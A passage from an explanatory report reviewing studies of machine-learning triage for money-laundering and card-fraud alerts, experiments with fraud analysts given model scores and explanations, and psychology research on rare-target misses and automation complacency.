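| Payment history and degree features | 91.6% | 2,748 | 252 | 22,148 |
| Payment history, degree features and random walks, verdicts at once | 95.5% | 2,865 | 135 | 22,265 |

The model with degree features closes 77,852 alerts in all, and one in 309 of them is a true case. If a review takes ten minutes, the bank saves about 51 hours of review time for each true case it misses. Precision rises from 3% to 12%, so about 88% of the remaining alerts are still false.

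The number of lost cases also depends on how many of the alerts are true cases. *Data-driven effort strengthens the fight against money laundering*, an analysis by Denmark's central bank, found that about 5% of a large Danish bank's alerts in 2019 ended up in a report. At that rate, the same model would lose 420 true cases per 100,000 alerts instead of 252.

### Verdicts that arrive late

The last row of the table isn't realistic. The random walks rely on knowing, every day, which accounts reviewers had found suspicious up to the day before, but investigations take much longer than a day.

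Eddin and colleagues therefore tested a version for late verdicts. They trained a preliminary model on half of the training data and used its guesses for recent days, when reviewers wouldn't have finished. The random walks improved on the payment-history model by at most 6.4 points with verdicts seven days late, and by less with verdicts a month late. But once the model had degree features, the delayed random walks added nothing.

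Degree features don't require any verdicts, so 91.6% is the more realistic figure. It also fits the paper's headline claim of over 90%.

Another of the paper's results has the same problem. The model did best when its network included 30 days of suspicious transfers but only one day of legitimate ones, and such a network also needs much less storage. But a bank can only discard legitimate transfers after a day if it knows by then which ones are legitimate. If it takes seven days to find out, the bank has to keep all transfers for at least that long.

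### Which old transactions to train on

In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020), Jullum, Løland and colleagues used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, to test which transactions a model should be trained on. DNB's staff first do a simplified check of each alert and dismiss those that look legitimate. They group the rest into cases, and experienced inspectors decide which cases to report. Some unreported alerts are therefore dismissed at the first check, and others after a full investigation. The researchers added a random sample of ordinary transactions that had never raised an alert, and assumed they were all legitimate.

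The training set covered transactions from April 2014 to June 2016, and the test set covered the second half of 2016. The test set contained 2,410 ordinary transactions, 2,410 unreported alerts and 147 reported transactions.

Researchers often train such models only on reported and ordinary transactions, partly because banks may not store the alerts they dismiss. Jullum and colleagues compared this approach with two alternatives, using the same number of training transactions for each. The table shows ranking scores (AUC), which give the probability that a model scores a random reported transaction above a random unreported one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

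| Training data | Ranking score, all transactions | Ranking score, alerts only | Share to check to find 95% of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, unreported alerts and ordinary | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| Reported and ordinary | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |
| Reported and unreported alerts | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |

A model trained without dismissed alerts is much worse at telling alerts worth reporting from false ones. It has learned only how reported transactions differ from ordinary ones, and false alerts differ from them too. Leaving ordinary transactions out of the training data does almost no harm if the model only has to rank alerts. A bank that wants a triage model therefore needs its dismissed alerts far more than a sample of ordinary transactions.

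The model trained on all three types found 95% of the reports in 1,565 checks, 36% fewer than the roughly 2,430 it would have taken to find them by checking the bank's alerts in no particular order. For 80% of the reports, the reduction was 51%. In this test set, the 95% target means missing about seven reports and the 80% target about 29. Because the test included only 147 reports, a few high or low scores could change these reductions noticeably, and Jullum and colleagues say they use the measure with care.

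The researchers expect slightly better results in production, where a larger share of transactions is ordinary and easy to recognise. But if the bank scored every transaction, its workload could grow. If there were 100 times as many ordinary transactions as in the test, and 1% of them scored above the cut-off, reviewers would have about 2,400 extra transactions to check, far more than the 865 checks the model saved. If the bank used the model only to rank existing alerts, it would avoid these extra checks, and the saving at 95% would be at least 36%.

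### Limiting the share of launderers among cleared accounts

The lower threshold that Guéneau and colleagues tested in 2025 limits the share of launderers among the cleared accounts, which is a type of false discovery rate. A bank can't learn how many of the alerts it closes are real just by fixing the false positive rate at 20%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the threshold. In effect, it sorts the accounts by score and raises the threshold as far as possible while keeping the estimated share of launderers among the accounts below it within the limit.

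The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It reads three months of a company's payments in order, while some of the comparison models used only totals and averages. With a 2% limit, the best transformer cleared 88% of the innocent companies, and gradient-boosted trees using the totals cleared 5%. A simpler model using the totals couldn't meet the limit.

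Raising the limit from 2% to 3% clears about 193 more innocent companies but also 26 more launderers. About one in eight of these additional companies is a launderer, compared with one in 20 in the whole test set.

The transformer could find 72% of the launderers if reviewers accepted 80% of alerts being false. That share is lower than the usual 95%, but Guéneau and colleagues had deliberately included extra launderers because all the models might have done equally badly at the real prevalence. With fewer launderers, the same threshold would produce a larger share of false alerts.

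The limit also depends on knowing how common launderers are. If there are twice as many as the bank thinks, and the undetected ones get similar scores to the known ones, a 2% limit lets through about 4%.

### Tests from 2026

Tariq and Hassani (2026), in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*, propose ExSTraQt, a secondary detector that would take the alerts from a cautious rule-based system and correct that system's mistakes. ExSTraQt groups connected accounts, measures how much of the money leaving or reaching an account travels onward and through how many other accounts, and passes these measurements to gradient-boosted trees. Since banks have weeks to file a report, Tariq and Hassani suggest running ExSTraQt periodically instead of in real time.

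The tests used simulated bank transactions from IBM and a record of phishing on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, rather than real bank alerts. Real alerts are hard to get, and *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) notes that public datasets usually label activity as suspicious or not, without recording what a bank decided about an alert.

ExSTraQt scored higher than earlier methods on most of these datasets, using a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. It caught about 70% of laundering transactions in the simulations where roughly 0.1% of transactions were laundering, but only 26–31% where the share was about half that.

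With simulated data, researchers know about every crime, including those a bank would miss. But Tariq and Hassani scored all transactions, while a secondary detector would score only those the rules had already flagged. Ranking flagged transactions appears to be harder, since the ranking score in the DNB results fell from 0.907 to 0.822 when the test covered only alerts.

In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, report a newer test on real bank data. Their model looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. They trained it on data from January 2025 onwards and tested it on four weeks in December 2025. Precision was 91% and sensitivity was 82%.

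Some of the labels came from police orders to seize funds, so they depend less on the bank's own reviewers than the labels in the older studies do. The model's inputs also include the number of police orders a customer has received. If that number includes any of the orders that produced the labels, the results would overstate the model's performance.

The sensitivity figure is harder to interpret because the test covers only reviewed cases. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which reviewers can investigate about 100. In live use, reviewers confirmed 89% of the model's alerts, or about 89 mules a week. If just 0.5% of the other 24,900 or so cases were also mules, the system would miss about 125 a week and find at most 42% of all mules, around half of the reported sensitivity.

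The lack of verdicts also makes low scores hard to check. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the scores to work as probabilities, and those above the cut-off of 0.8 closely matched the outcomes. Below it, each range of scores contained eight labelled cases or fewer, too few to tell whether the probabilities were accurate. A bank would need accurate probabilities in this range to close low-scoring alerts automatically.

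### What old verdicts leave out

Tests on old alerts can't measure crime that the rules never flagged. If the rules catch 80% of illicit transactions, as in the earlier million-transaction example, and a triage model keeps 91.6% of those, the test result is 91.6%, but only about 73% of all illicit transactions reach a reviewer.

Adding ordinary transactions doesn't fix this. If the DNB model had given a high score to a launderer whom the rules had missed, Jullum and colleagues would have counted that score as a false positive. Laundering is rare enough that this probably happened seldom, if at all. But finding missed launderers is one of the main reasons to look beyond the alerts, and a model would score worse on this test for doing so.

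The reviewers' verdicts contain mistakes too. In the million-transaction example, reviewers wrongly closed 200 illicit alerts and escalated 999 legitimate ones. In a test like this, a model that copied their decisions exactly would get a perfect result despite repeating all of these mistakes, and would look better than one that correctly kept the 200 illicit alerts. Past mistakes can also affect the scores of new alerts, because the DNB model's inputs included the outcomes of earlier alerts about the same sender and receiver.

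For the same reason, it's hard to say how bad it is to lose 252 true cases out of 3,000. Counting reports gives them all the same weight, but some matter more than others. If the model mostly closes alerts that led to weak reports, which the bank filed to protect itself, the police may lose very little. If it mostly closes alerts about unusual schemes that only an experienced reviewer would recognise, the loss could be serious.

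Researchers can avoid reviewers' inconsistencies by labelling accounts with a fixed rule. Lim and colleagues did this with five datasets, one from a real interbank payment network, by marking an account as positive in any period in which it had a flagged transaction. They acknowledge that real case labels are noisier, arrive later and involve an investigator's judgement. Their test therefore has less label noise, but it is less like the decision a bank has to make.

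These tests also assume that reviewers would make the same decisions about the remaining alerts after the model had removed the rest. With the degree-feature model, one alert in eight would be a true case instead of one in 33, and the same staff would have about 45 minutes for each alert instead of ten. Suppose that all 3,000 true cases are crimes and that reviewers originally catch 75% of them, or 2,250. After triage they see only 2,748, so they have to catch 82% of those to do as well as before. More time and a higher share of true cases might be enough. But a bank might use the model to cut staff, leaving reviewers no more time than before.

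The test also becomes harder to repeat once the bank starts closing alerts automatically, because reviewers no longer judge low-scoring alerts. A randomised audit would still provide some verdicts, but a sample of 1,000 alerts closed by the degree-feature model would contain only about three true cases, so even a fairly large audit would give only a rough estimate of how many true cases the model closes.

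## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

Tests on old alerts can't show how often reviewers are wrong or whether a machine's score helps them. To find out, researchers need professionals to judge cases with known outcomes, some with the score and some without it. This is easier in payment fraud, where cardholders' disputes reveal many outcomes.

Two linked experiments with the same online retailer and the same three professional analysts reached opposite conclusions about accuracy. When the analysts could see the model's score, they made more mistakes in the results published in 2021 but fewer in those published in 2022.

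The retailer's model gives each purchase a score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and refuses those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the ones in between, along with some that special rules pick out. They look at the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account.

Both experiments drew their purchases from this review band, so the sensitivities and false positive rates below describe only the analysts' decisions within it.

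### A sample that was half fraud

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of a model's score help fraud analysts. The analysts approved or refused 1,300 purchases from November 2019, selected so that about half were fraudulent. They first saw only the purchase data, then also the score, and finally the score with an explanation from one of three standard methods, LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

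| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The analysts worked a quarter faster with the score, but their accuracy apparently fell to no better than chance. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the 0.10 threshold Jesus and colleagues chose but not at the usual 0.05.

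The two groups of purchases also contained different shares of fraud. The published rates are consistent with 92 frauds among the 200 purchases reviewed with data only, and 104 among the 196 reviewed with the score. Analysts approve most purchases, so their accuracy falls when a sample contains more fraud. If half the purchases in each group had been fraudulent, the same sensitivities and false positive rates would give accuracies of 60.1% with data only and 52.7% with the score. About a third of the 11-point drop therefore comes from the difference in fraud share.

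The score didn't make the analysts agree with each other more, either. All three judged the same purchases in about an eighth of each sample, or about 25 of 200. On these, pairs of analysts agreed 77% of the time with data only and 63% with the score, which is no better than would be expected by chance. Jesus and colleagues suspect that this set of purchases was too small.

### The real fraud rate

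In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in a setting closer to the analysts' normal work. They kept the band's real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 purchases for each condition. Analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, who might ring the customer.

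The experiment also included two placebo conditions. In one, the explanation listed random inputs to the model. In the other, it listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the house number or the seconds in the purchase's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy | Escalated | Mean time | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
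| Data and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Score and random explanation | 38.7% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 29.9% | 9.5% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

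Suppose the analysts review 1,000 purchases, of which 150 are fraudulent. With data only, they stop about 73 frauds and wrongly stop about 159 of the 850 legitimate purchases. With the score, they stop about 74 frauds and wrongly stop about 102 legitimate purchases. The score therefore prevents about 57 wrongful stops but makes no real difference to the number of frauds caught, and about half the frauds get through either way.

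About 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase come from fewer escalations, and this figure depends on an assumed time for the senior analyst's work. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for each escalated purchase to cover that work, which raised the average by about 35 seconds with data only and 13 seconds with the score. Without the added time, the analysts took about 44 seconds per purchase with data only and 38 with the score.

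These rates are much worse than those in the earlier $600 phone example, where the hypothetical reviewers caught 75% of frauds and wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate payments. With the measured rates of 49.3% and 12%, that shop's review band shrinks from 1.8–25% to 4.0–13.4%, so fewer purchases are worth sending to reviewers.

### Measuring errors in money

Accuracy treats a missed $5 fraud and a lost $5,000 sale as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions, which they call percent dollar regret (PDR):

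PDR = [Σ *v* × (β + δλ) over wrongly refused purchases + Σ *v* × α over missed frauds] ÷ [Σ *v* × (1 + λ) over all legitimate purchases]

Here *v* is the price of a purchase, and Σ means adding up over all purchases of that kind. The other symbols are estimates based on sales records and conversations with the analysts:

- λ = 3 is the customer's future business, as a multiple of this purchase.
- α = 3 is the cost of a missed fraud, also as a multiple of the purchase. It includes the lost goods, card-company fees and the risk of attracting more fraudsters. (The paper prints it as −3, but the formula needs a positive cost.)
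- β = 0.5 is the chance that a wrongly refused customer doesn't complete the purchase with another card. The researchers had no data on this and picked even odds.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the customer never comes back.

A wrong refusal therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the purchase price. A missed fraud costs three times the purchase price, which is 3.75 times the cost of a wrong refusal.

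Accuracy rose while the money lost barely changed because the score cut the cost of wrong refusals by a third but hardly reduced the larger cost of missed frauds. If all 1,000 purchases cost $100, wrong refusals would cost the retailer about $12,700 with data only and $8,200 with the score. Missed frauds would cost about $23,100 with data only and $22,800 with the score.

Total losses in this example fall from 10.5% to 9.1% of possible revenue, while measured losses fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%. Real purchases vary in price, so a few expensive mistakes can outweigh many cheap ones. The LIME condition, for example, had the highest accuracy of all seven conditions and also the highest losses.

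Amarasinghe and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in losses between conditions, even when they varied all the estimates. But 500 purchases per condition may be too few to detect a modest difference. If the 0.6-point drop is real, it would be worth about $2,000 to a retailer per 1,000 reviews, at $100 a purchase.

They suggest that the score didn't reduce losses because the model relies on the same signals as the analysts. This is the correlation problem from the theory of two-stage systems. It may explain why the analysts caught no more fraud, but it fits the drop in wrong refusals less well. If the score caused that drop, it must have given the analysts some information they weren't already using.

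### Real explanations did no better than fake ones

Each explanation listed the six inputs that affected the score most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The real explanations didn't significantly change accuracy or losses compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts down by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Analysts made similar decisions when the explanations were random or irrelevant as when they were real.

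The analysts noticed that the fake explanations were bad, and rated the quality of their information lower than when they had no score or explanation. With real explanations they felt better informed and more confident, but none of these differences in perception affected how well they did. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with a real explanation.

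All five conditions with explanations had lower sensitivity than the score alone. If this effect is real, analysts given a real explanation would stop only about 60 of 150 frauds, compared with 74 when given the score alone. But each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a ten-point difference is about eight purchases.

The explanations often contradict each other, which is one reason to doubt them. Jesus and colleagues found that LIME and TreeInterpreter explanations of the same scores shared only 23.5% of their inputs, or between one and two out of six. The same input also appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations, so it can't have told the analysts much about any particular purchase.

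In interviews after the later experiment, one analyst said it was faster to ignore explanations that made no sense, while another carefully checked them against the data. The analysts wanted explanations that were easy to verify and a record of their past accuracy. One asked for all the important information in one window, to avoid scrolling.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The analysts missed most of the fraud in the half-fraud sample, probably because they were used to a band in which about one purchase in seven is fraudulent and kept refusing purchases at about their usual rate. With data only, they refused 25% of purchases in the half-fraud sample and 22% at the real fraud rate. With the score, they refused 22% and 17%. Fraud was more than three times as common in the half-fraud sample, but they refused only slightly more often.

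The artificial fraud rate explains why the analysts looked so inaccurate in 2021, but reweighting alone can't explain why they did worse with the score. Applying the 2021 sensitivities and false positive rates to a sample with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of 77.0% with data only, almost the same as the 76.6% that Amarasinghe and colleagues measured. With the score, it gives 72.1%, while they measured 82.2%.

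Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar fraud rate may also have changed how the analysts made decisions. Perhaps the score confused them because purchases with medium scores were fraudulent far more often than usual. The analysts had also already used the score and explanations in the earlier experiment.

The difference between the two experiments may also be due to chance, which is probably the simplest explanation. The score raised the false positive rate by 3.8 percentage points in one experiment and lowered it by 6.7 in the other, and the gap between these effects is a little under two standard errors. The later result deserves more weight because it comes from a larger sample with a realistic fraud rate.

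### Weaknesses in the design

Three analysts are a very small sample, even if they make thousands of decisions. The statistical tests mostly count purchases, so they indicate how these three would do on more purchases but provide little evidence about how other analysts would do. One analyst was much faster than the others. In the 2024 version of the paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between the analysts and still found that the score saved about 28 seconds. They also note that the retailer had no other analysts available for this work.

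In both experiments, the analysts saw the data-only purchases first, then those with scores, and then those with explanations. Practice, boredom or a change of habits could therefore look like an effect of the new information. In the later experiment, the analysts may simply have become more lenient, as they approved 72% of purchases with data only, 81% with the score and about 86% in the last two conditions.

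If analysts had only become more lenient when the score appeared, they would have let more fraud through. They didn't, so either the score or practice must have helped. But the later fall in sensitivity could equally be due to growing leniency or to the explanations making analysts worse at detecting fraud.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also counted every escalated purchase as a correct decision, because senior analysts usually decide correctly. This could make the data-only condition look better than it was, since it had the most escalations. The published percentages are consistent with 29 escalations with data only (3 frauds and 26 legitimate purchases) and 11 with the score (3 frauds and 8 legitimate purchases). Without these escalations, sensitivity is 46.4% with data only and 47.2% with the score, and the false positive rates are 19.9% and 12.2%. The benefit of the score therefore doesn't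 depend on counting escalations as correct, although much of the time saving does.

Neither paper explains how the researchers labelled purchases that the retailer had refused in 2019, so some labels may come from an earlier reviewer's opinion.

The experiments also cover only purchases the model was unsure about. Their scores fell between 500 and 617, which leaves little room to separate good purchases from bad ones, and a score might help more in a queue with a wider range. Money laundering reviewers generally get the most suspicious cases instead of the middling ones and spend much longer than a minute on each, so the analysts' error rates can't simply be applied to a bank's alert queue.

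The analysts had fewer purchases to review in the time available than in their real work, and one described the experiment as much less stressful. But they got no feedback on their mistakes, whereas their managers normally provide it.

### Comparing the analysts with the model alone

Neither paper reports how the model would perform if it alone decided the purchases in the review band. The published figures are enough to calculate results for only the two simplest policies, approving or refusing every purchase in the band.

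Approving every purchase would be 85% accurate, which is more accurate than the analysts were in any condition, but it would let through every fraud. For 1,000 purchases at $100 each, this would cost the retailer $45,000, or 13.2% of possible revenue, compared with about $31,000 when analysts review the purchases with the score. Refusing every purchase would cost $68,000. By this measure, each review costs the retailer about $14 less than approving everything, before wages, so the analysts seem worth employing despite their lower accuracy.

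A fairer comparison would let the model refuse the riskiest purchases in the band. With the score, the analysts stopped 102 legitimate purchases and 74 frauds, 176 purchases in all. To match them, the model would need to find 74 frauds among the 176 purchases with the highest scores, a precision of 42% in a band where 15% of purchases are fraudulent. Neither paper gives the fraud rate at different scores within the band, so it's impossible to tell whether the model could do this.

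*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used simulated analysts on the same fraud task. These are models trained to make the analysts' decisions from the same information. A simulated analyst can help test whether an explanation contains useful information, but it doesn't show how the retailer's own model would perform with a cut-off inside the band.

The experiments therefore show that analysts did better than a policy of approving every uncertain purchase. They do not show whether analysts who see the score do better than a well-chosen threshold, which the retailer would need to know before replacing them.

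### Bank reviewers in 2025 and 2026

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the error rates of bank reviewers with and without a machine's help. Recent studies of anti-money-laundering staff mostly report either opinions or results from live systems.

Zhang and colleagues ran their money-mule detector live for a month, with a language model writing an explanation of each alert for three full-time analysts. The analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, up from 61% under the bank's old rules, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Precision improved a lot, but most of the improvement could come from better alerts, and nobody compared decisions on the same alerts with and without the explanations. The analysts said the explanations reduced their mental effort, but a persuasive explanation could also make them confirm more alerts without being right more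 often.

In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared two kinds of explanation for suspicious cryptocurrency activity and preferred those that traced a path through the transactions over those that listed features. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology company gave AI-drafted reports ratings of 70% for completeness and 61% for time savings. The 61% is an average rating on a percentage scale, so it doesn't mean that the investigators worked 61% faster. The fraud analysts felt better informed with explanations that didn't help them, so ratings like these are weak evidence of better decisions.

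The closest recent experiment in finance was in lending. According to Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers in a field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations. Relying too much on a score could cause similar problems in fraud review, but a loan officer has more time than an analyst who has under a minute per purchase.

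### Security alerts as a comparison

Computer security teams, like bank reviewers, sort through large numbers of automatic alerts that are mostly false, and they are easier to recruit in large numbers. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial in which 167 security analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails. One group got the emails in random order, a second got them in an order chosen by AI without knowing it had been, and a third got the AI's order along with its verdicts and reasons. Assigning people to separate groups avoids the fixed order of conditions in the fraud experiments, and comparing the second group with the other two separates the effect of a better queue from the effect of advice. A bank could test a triage model with the same design.

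*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that picks out the most relevant information about a possible network attack. The assistant learns from past investigations which types of information are useful for which alerts. It shows the user the information it picked, with the evidence for and against each type of attack, but doesn't recommend an answer.

The user study had 13 participants, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts in each of three conditions:

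| Condition | Accuracy | Mean time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All information | 65.4% | 187 s |
| Only the assistant's selection | 86.5% | 142 s |
| Assistant's selection, which users could change | 65.4% | 183 s |

The assistant's selection raised the number of correct answers from 34 out of 52 to 45. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, in which the software tended to mistake harmless activity for an attack. Nobody got these right when shown all the information. Each condition contained only one such alert, so the result depends heavily on which ones Singh and colleagues chose. The software alone got nine of the 12 alerts right (75%), a lower rate than participants achieved with its selection, but 12 alerts are too few for a firm comparison.

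When users could bring back the information that the assistant had left out, the whole improvement disappeared. This condition always came last, so tiredness may partly explain the result. Participants also said it was like having two versions of the assistant that sometimes disagreed, and they didn't know which to believe.

ContextBuddy may have helped because it removed information, while the explanations in the fraud experiments gave analysts more to read. One of the fraud analysts also asked for something close to this shorter, better-chosen screen. But experienced analysts already know where to look, and the assistant learned from simulated investigators, so the improvement could be much smaller for professionals.

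## Laboratory experiments on rare targets, machine advice and double checking

The retailer's fraud analysts missed about half of the fraud they reviewed, and neither experiment showed why. Psychologists have studied similar mistakes among baggage screeners, radiologists and factory inspectors, who also look for something rare, often after a machine or a colleague has checked the same item. Most of these experiments use images that people judge in seconds, while a money-laundering reviewer spends minutes reading an account history, so some results apply to banks much better than others.

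### People miss more when targets are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern when young adults looked for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and birds. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when 2% did.

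In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study.

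The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the session. They wrongly reported 20% of the healthy cases as abnormal at work and 27% in the session, though this difference could be due to chance. The 15 cancers missed at work were visible. In the session, all six radiologists found the same seven of them, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated when they think a real patient is involved, which would make the result harder to attribute to motivation. But people who know they are taking a test may also try harder.

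Illicit alerts are rare enough in a bank's queue for the prevalence effect to appear. In the earlier million-transaction example, 3.8% of the alerts are illicit, not far from the 2% in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. A triage model that raises precision from 3% to 12% might therefore help reviewers catch a larger share of the illicit alerts they see, as well as saving them time.

Auditors, by contrast, are looking for rare cases. In the example, only about 1% of closed alerts and one in 4,900 unflagged transactions are illicit. Auditors may therefore overlook much of this crime, and the bank would then believe that its system misses less than it does.

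Reviewers could be especially likely to miss rare types of crime, even when other crime is common in their queue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

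When the retailer's fraud analysts had only the purchase data, they caught a smaller share of frauds in the sample where half the purchases were fraudulent than in the sample with the real fraud rate. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect. The two samples contained different purchases, but the closest evidence to alert review still doesn't directly support the effect.

### Caution, haste and feedback

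People who rarely see a target may answer "no" too quickly, stop searching too early, or demand stronger evidence before they answer "yes". A bank would need a different remedy for each.

Fleck and Mitroff tested the first explanation by letting half of their 20 participants correct their previous answer. After corrections, these participants missed 4% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 10% when 2% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Before the corrections, they missed 27% of the rare tools. False alarms stayed below 1% throughout. Many participants had evidently seen the tool but pressed "no" out of habit.

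This explanation is the least relevant to banks because participants answered in under three seconds on average, while closing an alert usually takes several steps and a written reason. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research showing that the correction option doesn't remove the prevalence effect in harder searches.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated people's ability to tell targets from non-targets from their decision criterion, the amount of evidence they need before saying "yes". When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but that ability barely changed. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

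The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

A stricter criterion alone doesn't seem to explain the mammography results either. Under the usual bell-curve model, a criterion strict enough to cut false positives from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. The radiologists therefore seem to have been worse at recognising cancer during normal work, although 50 healthy cases are too few to estimate the false positive rates precisely enough to be sure.

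It is harder to tell whether people miss rare targets because they stop searching early or because they require more evidence, since both lead to more "no" answers. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the effect to the standard of evidence in searches of moving displays, but *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) lists both as possible causes. A checklist or more time could help a reviewer who stops at the first innocent explanation, but a reviewer who has read everything and still finds the evidence unconvincing would need a different standard for what counts as suspicious.

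Of the three explanations, a stricter criterion seems the most likely to affect alert review, since it doesn't depend on reviewers working fast. But reviewers' incentives to escalate encourage a looser criterion.

Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. In the pooled results, the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of "correct, no target" messages leads people to expect no target. Summaries after a block of trials had no such effect, but all that evidence came from one publication.

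Without feedback, people can drift the other way. Lyu and colleagues (2021) describe a 2018 experiment by Levari and colleagues in which volunteers judged whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. As blue dots became rarer, the volunteers called more of the purplish ones blue. In search tasks, leaving out feedback has mostly just removed the extra caution.

Since bank reviewers get feedback late or not at all, the prevalence effect may be weaker in banks than in laboratories that give instant feedback. If bank reviewers behave like Levari's volunteers, they could also start to escalate customers they would once have considered ordinary when fewer alerts involve suspicious customers. None of these experiments tested this on bank staff.

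### Trusting alarms and trusting silence

People can trust a warning system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. Too many false alarms reduce compliance because people start to ignore alarms, while missed targets reduce reliance because people start checking for themselves.

A reviewer who sees only alerts cannot at first rely on the absence of an alert as a sign that a transaction is legitimate. For this reviewer, rare targets and frequent false alarms are the same problem, since both mean that few alerts are real. If 95% of alerts are false, a reviewer who expects the next one to be false will usually be right, but the danger is that they will read it less carefully.

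Reliance on software matters once the software sorts or summarises the evidence. Suppose a program highlights five payments in a customer's history but not a sixth that would have explained the scheme. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted payments will miss the sixth. A reviewer can also miss an illicit alert because a triage model gave it a low score.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes this as complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little and overlook its failures. They can fail to act on a real problem or follow the machine's wrong advice. Both experts and novices do this, and the risk is greater with highly reliable machines, particularly those that give no explanations. People are more alert with less reliable machines, but in one study the paper cites, they still detected fewer errors than when they did the task by hand.

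In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested reliance by asking 42 students to inspect pictures of 320 circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Half worked alone. The others received pictures with red marks around defects that a robot had supposedly detected, and had to find anything it had missed or wrongly marked. To record where participants looked, the researchers blurred each picture except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse.

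The marks were correct and complete for the first 240 boards, but the robot missed five defects among the last 80. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five (a miss rate of 15%), while those working after the robot found 3.30 (34%). The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, so the evidence is fairly weak.

Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. If reviewers do this too, a bank wouldn't notice by checking whether they opened every page and spent long enough on each alert.

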